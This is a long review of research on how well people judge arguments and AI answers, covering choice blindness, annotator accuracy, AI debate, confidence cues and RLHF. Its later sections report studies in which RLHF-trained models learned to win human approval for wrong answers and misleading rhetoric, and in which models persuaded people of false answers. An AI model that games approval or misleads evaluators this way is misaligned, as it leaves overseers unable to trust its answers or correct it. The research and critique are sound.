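Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also acknowledged that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that some may have been right that another factor mattered more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

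A reason can probably be informative without being complete. If someone prefers the speed limit argument that mentions whether drivers will obey, and gives that as the reason, the detail may have counted in its favour even if the person would have chosen the other argument if that one had come last. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause correctly when it was noticeable and plausible. An annotator could therefore be right about a missing fact or an insult but unaware of the effect of order. Plausibility isn't enough, though, because the description of the crib was also a plausible cause.

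### Explaining a choice they didn't make

The stocking study could only show that people in general were wrong, because nobody could tell whose choices had been influenced by position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, they used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

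Participants noticed 13% of the switches at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers also counted every sign of later detection. Their explanations for the faces they hadn't chosen were about as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

People can also fail to notice when their stated opinions are changed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral questions. About 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

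In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, they saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. People pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

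In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about how bright the planet was.

That case is striking but not typical. Wu used language models to trace each reason back to one of the two answers, then checked the results by hand:

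| Reason given after a swap | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Matched the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the answer on the page | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |

People were therefore more likely to describe the answer they had chosen than the one in front of them. This suggests that they often remembered something real about their choice. But over a third of the reasons were as vague as "Good response. I like it", which would fit almost any text.

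The 91% of swaps that people didn't report also overstates how often they were fooled. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, counting their answers to a questionnaire at the end. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that many participants in such experiments are not really blind to the switch and may notice it without reporting it. People who miss a change can also keep their original judgment. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had people rate faces and then showed them altered ratings. People missed about 41% of the changes, but when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of trials.

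Many of the choices in Wu's study may have reflected weak preferences, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Someone who barely preferred one answer has little reason to object when the other appears.

Choice blindness experiments show that people can write convincing explanations for choices they never made, so a fluent, specific reason may not be what caused a choice. A reason can also describe the chosen text accurately even though something else caused the choice. But the experiments don't show that people's reasons for their real choices are usually false. Stated reasons are most useful for finding possible causes, which researchers can then test.

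### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can test whether a feature makes an argument more persuasive by changing it and seeing whether people choose differently. People don't have to know or explain why they chose. Suppose researchers want to know whether the false promise that no child will be run over helps argument A for the lower speed limit. They could write a second version that promises only fewer accidents, then randomly assign 100 people to compare the original with argument B and another 100 to compare the new version with B. If 60 out of 100 choose the original and 45 out of 100 choose the new version, the promise appears to have raised A's share by 15 percentage points. The standard error is about 7 points, so this would be only moderate evidence.

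This method could also settle the question about contrast. Researchers could take a justification from Llama 2 70B and replace its refutation with an equally long point in favour of the chosen argument. Because the model and the length would stay the same, any change in people's choices would be due to the replacement.

Changing only one thing is the hard part. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* shows how researchers can attempt it with a language model. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, mostly from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, and one was meant to be more emotional than the other. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the neutral one to be more emotional, with the same meaning. This gave four versions of each pair:

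| | Emotional argument | Neutral argument |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| One side calmer | Calmer | Unchanged |
| One side more emotional | Unchanged | More emotional |
| Both rewritten | Calmer | More emotional |

Annotators never compared an argument with its own rewrite. That comparison would have made the difference in emotion obvious, and they might have answered according to whether they thought emotion *should* count.

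Five people judged every version for convincingness and emotion, and could call a tie on either. In a separate check, raters gave a sample of the rewrites an average of 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences. The rewrites changed the judged emotion in the intended direction in all five sets of arguments.

Agreement on convincingness was fairly low. The average alpha was 0.469, even counting only the two annotators in each group who agreed most. All five annotators gave the same answer for 10.2% of pairs, compared with about 1% if everyone had picked one of the three options at random. At least three gave the same answer for 77.9% of pairs, but random answers would produce such a majority 63% of the time.

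When the level of emotion in an argument was changed, annotators' answers stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the set of arguments. In the parliamentary debates, answers shifted towards the more emotional version 8 percentage points more often than away from it. In a set of English web debates, the two shifts were about equally common, at roughly 18% each. In a set of German arguments about mostly factual claims, answers shifted away from the more emotional version in 30% of cases and towards it in 14%.

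One of the German arguments was about whether sharks can get cancer. The more emotional version called sharks the kings of the oceans and their illness deeply disturbing, but neither description is evidence that sharks get cancer. The researchers suggest that emotion may be less useful, or even harmful, when a topic calls for factual evidence.

However, the German set mostly tests the effect of adding emotion. Its supposedly emotional arguments were less emotional than the neutral ones, and making them calmer had little effect, but making the neutral ones more emotional had a large effect. The difference between this set and the parliamentary debates could therefore come from the topics or from the rewrites.

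The way the researchers counted changes is a bigger problem. If an annotator preferred the emotional argument in the original pair, the researchers counted any later change of answer as emotion helping. If the annotator preferred the neutral one, they counted any change as emotion hurting. Suppose annotators ignore emotion, prefer the emotional argument in 60% of the original pairs, and switch sides at random 40% of the time. Emotion would then seem to help in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases and hurt in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, an 8-point gap the same size as the one in the parliamentary debates.

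Some of the measured effect may therefore come from annotators' ordinary inconsistency. But each annotator saw all four versions of a pair, and some may have repeated an earlier answer from memory, which would hide real effects. Showing each version to different people would prevent this. Adding rewrites that changed the wording but not the emotion would have helped measure how often choices change for other reasons.

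## Choosing the better-reasoned answer when the correct one is known

Changing one feature at a time can show what makes people prefer an argument, but not whether the argument they prefer is right. Checking that requires arguments about questions with known answers. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) collected 279 explanations of answers to such questions. They had annotators choose the better justified of two explanations, without telling them which answer was correct.

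Volunteers wrote these explanations in 2019 for a US government programme meant to help intelligence analysts write better-reasoned reports. They worked in 18 teams of 5 to 21 people and had 48 hours to work through a set of problems. For each problem, a team submitted one answer, with reasons averaging 162 words. Some problems came from admission tests for business and law schools. In others, teams had to work out where a photograph came from, predict the next move in a game of checkers or estimate the number of candies in a jar. After the researchers removed two accidental duplicates, 17 different problems remained.

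### What annotators had to check

One problem is set on a game show with two groups of 100 people. The host picks one of the 200 at random and asks whether this person has a flying licence. The person truthfully says no. The host then reveals that 20% of Group A and 60% of Group B have a licence. The task is to work out how likely it is that the person belongs to Group A.

Group A has 80 people without a licence and Group B has 40. The person must be one of these 120, so the probability is 80/120, or 67%. Bayes' theorem, the general rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

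P(Group A, given no licence) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4/0.6 = 67%

One team counted the people without licences in this way and answered 67%. Another team wrote out Bayes' theorem, defined each term, calculated 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 25% and chose Group B, which would be correct for someone who *has* a licence. An annotator who didn't notice that the second team had ignored the person's answer could easily prefer that team's explanation, which was longer and looked more technical.

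### Novices and experts

In the first study, 218 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 1,915 pairs of explanations. Three people judged each pair, and they could not call a tie. In the second study, six experts judged about 1,150 pairs from nine of the problems, with two people per pair. The experts were five postdoctoral researchers and a PhD student. All had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had graded logic coursework.

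Novices chose the explanation with the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Novices agreed with each other 70.58% of the time and experts 80.98%. Corrected for chance, those rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.41 and 0.62.

Part of the gap in accuracy between novices and experts arises because the two groups judged different sets of problems. Marcoci and colleagues found that, on the nine problems both groups judged, novices were right 66% of the time and experts 76%. The expert figure comes from only six people, so another six might do noticeably better or worse.

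The results varied greatly from problem to problem:

| Problem | Teams' answers that were correct | Novices chose the more accurate | Experts chose the more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzle | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critiquing an argument | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Reading comprehension | 75% | 69% | 87% |
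| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Logical reasoning | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Flying licence | 7% | 52% | 44% |

Only novices judged the other eight problems. They chose the more accurate explanation 74% of the time when teams had to identify a document's source, and 74% and 68% of the time on two more photographs. They did little better than guessing on a harder probability problem (55%), the checkers game (52%), a second reading passage (52%) and the candy jar (51%). On a second problem about critiquing an argument, they were right only 36% of the time.

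The most extreme figures depend on very few explanations. Apparently only one of the 16 teams got the pattern puzzle wrong, so the 98% means that novices almost always rejected that team's explanation. On the problem where novices scored 36%, about two of the 13 teams got it wrong, and one persuasive wrong explanation could have won most of its comparisons.

The flying-licence result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Only about one team in 15 had the correct answer, so most comparisons must have been between two wrong answers, one closer to 67% than the other. An expert could reasonably prefer a careful calculation that arrives at 25% to an unexplained guess of 50%, although the guess is closer. The experts' 44% may therefore be a poor measure of how well they judge reasoning. More generally, even a perfect judge of reasoning might not reach 100% on this test, because the better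 justified answer isn't always the more accurate one.

Annotators did more than reward length, though novices did only modestly better than a word count would have. On the nine shared problems, an explanation's accuracy correlated at 0.41 with its win rate among experts, 0.34 with its win rate among novices and 0.27 with its word count.

Novices' choices also seem surprisingly inconsistent. Marcoci and colleagues report that 73.9% of sets of three explanations were transitive for novices and 90.35% for experts, meaning that the choices within each set fit a single ranking. Choosing at random would give 75%, so either the novices had no consistent order of preference or the researchers used a stricter measure. The second seems likelier, because the novices did tend to choose the more accurate explanations.

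Annotators also tended to prefer explanations from larger teams, although nobody told them the team sizes. The table shows the estimated chance that they would choose the larger team's explanation:

| Team sizes | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 against 5 | 82% | 85% |
| 15 against 5 | 73% | 74% |
| 10 against 5 | 70% | 71% |
| 21 against 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 21 against 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 15 against 10 | 61% | 52% |

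Marcoci and colleagues treat this as further evidence of validity, because a larger team has more people who might find the solution or catch a mistake. Larger teams did give more accurate answers (a correlation of 0.35). But there were only four teams of 5 and four of 21, so one or two weak teams could have made a large difference. On the nine shared problems, team size correlated with win rate at only 0.16 for experts and 0.18 for novices, weaker than the percentages in the table suggest.

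### Agreeing on the wrong explanation

Agreement can be higher than accuracy because two annotators who make the same mistake still agree. If two novices were each right 62.2% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on

0.622² + 0.378² = 53%

of pairs. They actually agreed on 71%. Some problems were easier than others, which raises agreement because most people get the easy ones right. But repeating the calculation separately for each of the 17 problems and averaging the results gives only about 59%. Novices must also have reacted in similar ways to particular pairs of explanations.

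These figures give a rough estimate of how often novices were wrong together. Two novices disagreed on 29.4% of pairs, and in each of those cases one of them was right. Both were therefore right on 62.2 − 14.7 = 47.5% of pairs and both were wrong on the remaining 23.1%. So when two novices agreed, they agreed on the less accurate answer about a third of the time. For experts, the same calculation gives about a fifth. (This assumes that people agreed equally often on pairs with equally accurate answers, which the published agreement figures seem to include.)

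In the flying-licence problem, two annotators might both overlook the "no" and look for the explanation that best uses the 20% and 60%. They would then agree perfectly, because both would choose the explanation that arrives at 25%.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) contains a real example of a shared mistake. In the study, 90 students answered reasoning questions with two possible answers each, and on one question only 19% of them were right. Two students drawn at random would give the same answer to that question 69% of the time, almost as often as the novices agreed about explanations, but usually both would be wrong.

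### Asking three people instead of one

If novices' errors were independent, the majority of three would choose the more accurate explanation

0.622³ + 3 × 0.622² × 0.378 = 0.241 + 0.439 = 68%

of the time, a gain of nearly 6 percentage points over one novice. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof that the accuracy of a majority approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time.

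Shared errors reduce the gain from a majority vote, which only helps when people disagree. Three novices judging independently would split two to one on 71% of pairs, but given how often the real novices agreed, three of them would split on only about 44%. If those splits favoured the more accurate explanation by the same margin as in the independent case, the majority would be right about 66% of the time instead of 68%.

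The benefit of a larger panel is limited too. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, measured by how much its share of correct votes varies:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

The novices' accuracy and agreement imply that γ, the correlation between two voters' errors, is about 0.37. Three novices are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters, and a thousand to no more than 2.7. When most novices prefer the explanation with the less accurate answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

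*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier conference report on the same data, gives the novices' actual majority accuracy as 68%, the same as the prediction for independent errors. This is weak evidence of independence, because the two reports measured accuracy slightly differently. The experts' accuracy was also higher in the earlier report, at 78% instead of 74.4%, even though each pair had only two experts and neither could outvote the other. Some of the novices' apparent gain could therefore have come from the difference in scoring.

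A better test would use the same scoring throughout and account for some pairs being harder than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does this for panels of language models by simulating independent votes at each level of difficulty and comparing the result with the real majority.

### Would the result hold for language models?

A team that doesn't know the answer may write a short or hesitant explanation, which annotators can reject without finding the error. Language models can argue fluently for a wrong answer, so people might do worse than 62.2% with model-written explanations. Jones and colleagues found some evidence for this when they told GPT-4.5 to argue for either the right or the wrong answer in conversations with 123 students. On the final question, where the model always opposed the student's first answer, it persuaded the student 82% of the time when arguing for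 the wrong answer and 76% when arguing for the right one, a difference that could be due to chance. But the students had been unsure about these questions and heard only one side.

Explanations from models may also be harder to tell apart. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), four annotators chose the most convincing of four model-written explanations and found the choice difficult because the texts were so similar.

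The accuracy figures also leave out pairs with equally accurate answers, which can be most of the data. On the pattern puzzle, only about 15 of the 120 possible pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. Two strong models will often both be right, and then readers can't tell from the answers which explanation is better reasoned. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) addresses this case by having people compare model-written mathematical solutions on five qualities, including conciseness, with ties allowed. On a substantial share of pairs, two annotators independently reached the same clear verdict. Annotators often preferred one solution on some qualities and the other on the rest, so a single overall choice would have hidden part of their judgment.

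Finally, the problems had definite answers, and most included all the information needed to find them. Whether a town should lower its speed limit depends partly on values, so no answer key could settle it. Choosing well on logic problems is therefore at best indirect evidence that people can recognise sound arguments about policy.

To repeat the study with current models, researchers would need explanations of right and wrong answers to the same problems, preferably of similar length. Some of the wrong answers should be mistakes that the models made on their own, because a model may argue differently when told to defend an error. Novices and experts would then choose the better-justified explanation without knowing which answer was correct. Each pair would need enough judges to measure how often people make the same errors.

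*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that comes close to this. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. By design, about half the people judging started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards.

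That final accuracy is a little below the 62.2% for novices judging human explanations, but the tasks differ. Carro and colleagues asked which statement was true, not which side had justified its answer better, so readers could rely on what they already believed. Majority votes were 62.5% accurate, compared with about 61% for individuals in the pooled data. If three people were each right 61% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 66% of the time. The smaller gain is consistent with people making the same errors, although the sample is too small to rule out chance.

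Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a smaller improvement from a higher starting point. Two copies of GPT-4o cited sources and answered readers' questions as they debated COVID-19 claims that experts had already checked. Readers' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single GPT-4o advisor, which argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro and colleagues also found no improvement with a single advisor, so seeing a case for each answer seems to help people more than seeing a case for only one.

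*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a very small direct comparison of model answers, in which annotators judged 96 pairs and called 39 of them equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). A language model assigned the correctness scores, so some of the 16 mismatches could be its mistakes rather than the annotators'.

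## Confident wording and missed errors in model answers

People who read a language model's output usually have to judge its accuracy for themselves. Researchers have studied how well they do this with summaries, how-to guides, computer programs and other kinds of answers. Arguments contain factual claims too, so anything that makes people overlook errors in model answers could also distort a comparison of two arguments, although readers may expect an argument to sound surer than a summary.

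### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which errors lower the score people give an answer. They collected 900 answers from four language models and from human writers. The tasks were to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. One group of crowd workers scored each answer overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group looked for ten kinds of error. The table shows how often this second group reported each one, averaged over the five sources.

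| Error | What the answer does | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | States something false | 6.0% |
| Inconsistency | Misrepresents information in the request | 5.7% |
| Relevance | Goes off topic | 5.2% |
| Repetition | Repeats itself | 2.8% |
| Formatting | Ignores the required format or length | 2.6% |
| Refusal | Declines a reasonable request | 1.9% |
| Contradiction | Contradicts itself | 1.6% |
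| Fluency | Has spelling or grammar mistakes | 1.1% |
| Scope | Acts like a person or offers something a chatbot can't do | 0.7% |
| Harm | Is unsafe or offensive | 0.3% |

Workers saw two answers to the same request together but scored each one separately, a format that had produced the best agreement in earlier research.

The researchers then used a regression to predict an answer's overall score from its errors:

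predicted score = score without errors − (refusal weight × refusal) − (factuality weight × factual error) − …

Each error counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not, so its weight is the number of points it takes off. The weights come from Lasso, a form of regression that sets a weight to zero unless the error clearly improves the prediction.

Refusals lowered an answer's score the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies also lowered it, but by much less. Four kinds of error got zero weight, but these were also the rarest, and Lasso tends to shrink the weights of rare errors to zero. In a standard implementation with the researchers' settings, an error found in 1% of answers would have to lower the score by about one point before it got any weight. The zeros therefore don't show that people are indifferent to harmful answers. Rarity can't explain the low weight of factual errors, though,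 because workers reported them three times as often as refusals.

The people who gave the scores may not have cared much about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. False statements are harder to spot than refusals because readers often have to look them up. Even the workers who checked for errors, who had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, agreed least on factual errors. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected measure called Gwet's AC1, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

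Even an AC1 of 0.64 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because AC1 tends to be high when most answers have no error. Two people who each marked a random 16% of answers as having an error would score about 0.63. If the error reports were partly guesswork, the regression would also understate how much people care about the errors they notice.

The workers who had checked for errors also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors made people give them more weight. That is plausible, but the same people made both judgments, which would raise the correlation anyway.

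### Tone and reported errors

The researchers next tested whether an answer's tone affects the error reports. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound uncertain or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers judged 1,500 of the resulting answers. Because changing the style could also change the real number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

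| Style requested | Factual errors reported by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did in every style. The workers reported the most errors in the uncertain answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, although the researchers found the fewest in the uncertain answers and about twice as many in the assertive ones. The pattern was similar for inconsistencies. Complex language had no clear effect on the workers' reports of factual errors.

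The researchers' figures are less reliable than the crowd's. They checked only about 60 answers per style, so 12.5% and 24.6% amount to roughly 6 and 14 answers. They also knew what they were testing. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But none of this explains why crowd workers reported *more* errors in the uncertain answers.

A more likely explanation is that workers' poor general impression of an answer affected their judgment of its accuracy. Uncertain answers received the lowest overall scores, sometimes for good reason. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A worker who finds such an answer useless may mark it down for accuracy too. The table leaves out outright refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the instruction was to sound uncertain.

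The first experiment gives better evidence of this. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still reported more factual errors in them than in the other answers.

Asking about accuracy in a separate question therefore doesn't guarantee that people judge it separately. Someone who doesn't look up a claim has to rely on something else, and tone is easy to notice. In the speed limit example, argument B includes the caveat that the benefit depends on whether drivers obey, which makes it more accurate, but a hurried reader might take this as doubt about the whole case. Many of the workers probably were hurried. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically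 spent less than three minutes checking two answers for ten kinds of error.

A newer experiment varied the confidence signal but kept the main answer almost the same. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,151 American adults, who saw a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, chosen regardless of whether the answer was right. The signal was usually a label or a percentage, but one version used wording such as "Plant experts agree".

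People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those with a low-confidence signal. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the signal affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and the signal's effect did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect answers. Participants saw a screenshot of someone else's question, so they may have had little reason to check the answer.

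People also miss errors for reasons unrelated to tone. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four datasets in which people had labelled summaries as faithful or unfaithful to the original text. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Five language models rated each sentence, and people's labels matched the average of a summary's sentence ratings better than they matched this rule. A manual check found errors in a substantial share of the summaries that people had called faithful. Similarly, an annotator might call an argument accurate because most of its sentences are, even if it contains a false claim.

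### From preferences to training

In Hosking and colleagues' data, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall scores. This correlation may exaggerate the effect of tone, because workers rated assertiveness by how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and people may call an answer persuasive because they think it is good.

A preference for confident answers matters more when developers train language models on people's choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate program called the reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the language model to write more answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose confident answers, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for confidence itself.

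Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's model Command at the same overall score. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere.

More recent tests of reward models support the concern. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared direct answers with hedged versions of the same answers. All the reward models tested significantly preferred wrong answers without a hedge to wrong answers with one. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models gave hedged statements negative scores, but scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones.

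A dataset of answers about images showed the opposite preference. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers of similar length and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred ones. However, the ratings came from a language model, GPT-4V, not from people.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than human judges did. A trained model's style is therefore weak evidence of what the people who gave the feedback wanted.

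Training on feedback can make answers both more popular and more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. In the study's Marketplace test, the training also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements. The increase in vague wording suggests that overconfidence is only part of the problem.

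### Approval and correctness before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes people accept more wrong answers. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and wrote an argument for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers had correct answers for the first task and a full set of tests for the second.

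The 35 people who judged the arguments included teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per argument and could consult the text. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a specialised reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, as a substitute for a quick human check.

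| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, specialised reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Incorrect judgments, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The researchers calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A change in which questions it got wrong therefore can't explain the increase in that rate. Less effort doesn't explain it either, because people used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

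After the model was trained with the specialised reward model, people misjudged its answers more than half the time, and they had not done much better before the training. The error rates were high partly because the scoring counted "not sure" as a rejection, and therefore as a mistake whenever the model was right.

The researchers also tried rewarding correctness directly, then had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. In the reading task, the training did not improve the arguments, and people often said they were unsure. In the programming task, people's confidence became a better predictor of whether the code worked.

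This comparison suggests that the choice of reward largely caused the original increase in false positives. It also shows that approval can fail to reflect a real improvement. But developers can reward correctness directly only when they can check it, which they rarely can for an argument about policy.

### What a later replication found

The original results depended heavily on details of the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that it had drastically shortened the texts in the reading task. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to determine the correct answer. The reward models hadn't received the texts at all, so they had no sound basis for rewarding correct answers over wrong ones.

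Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they supplied the full texts, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but withheld the full texts, the model learned little and stayed near chance, so access to the texts made a large difference.

Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information deliberately, because people often judge answers without being able to read everything. That is a reasonable argument for limiting what the reward model sees, but a weaker one for withholding most of the text from the model that has to answer. The original paper also didn't mention the restriction.

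Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study in their replication, so we can't tell how many of the new model's remaining wrong answers people would have accepted. They also didn't retrain a model with the specialised reward model or on the programming task, although they found that the original code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

Wen and colleagues' human results are still valid for the models they trained. People accepted more wrong answers from those models after the models' training. But the results are poor evidence of how large the effect would be with a newer model and a sound training set-up.

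### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

Models can also persuade people of wrong answers when instructed to. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers and was about trivia, a common misconception or a future event. Some people worked alone, and others chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the chat partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

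| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer and lowered it more when arguing for the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

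In a follow-up study, the model DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders from the first study only when arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers chose those answers 34.7% of the time when DeepSeek argued for them and 28.2% of the time when a person did. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the messages that could explain Claude's advantage. Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and messages with more of these words tended to succeed more often. This difference statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging didn't predict whether quiz takers went along with a message.

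This evidence about conviction is only suggestive, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance and counted words without considering their context. Claude's messages also averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for people, and probably differed in other ways that the researchers didn't measure. DeepSeek used words of complete certainty even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, so those words can't be the whole explanation.

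Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. When people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer on a question despite Claude's arguments, they became less likely to follow its later advice. This drop did not occur with human persuaders. People can therefore become more cautious if they notice that a confident source is wrong, but a typical annotation task gives them no such feedback.

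### When confidence is a fair cue

It can be reasonable to trust a confident answer, but only if the source is more confident when it is right. Someone who knows a subject usually sounds surer than someone who is guessing, so a reader who can't check a claim might do well to consider how confident it sounds.

Recent evidence suggests that a language model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that models gave high confidence scores to wrong answers as well as right ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. They added up to 198–315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135–243% when they appeared as the user's. Both studies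 measured confidence as a number, which may not always match how confident an answer sounds.

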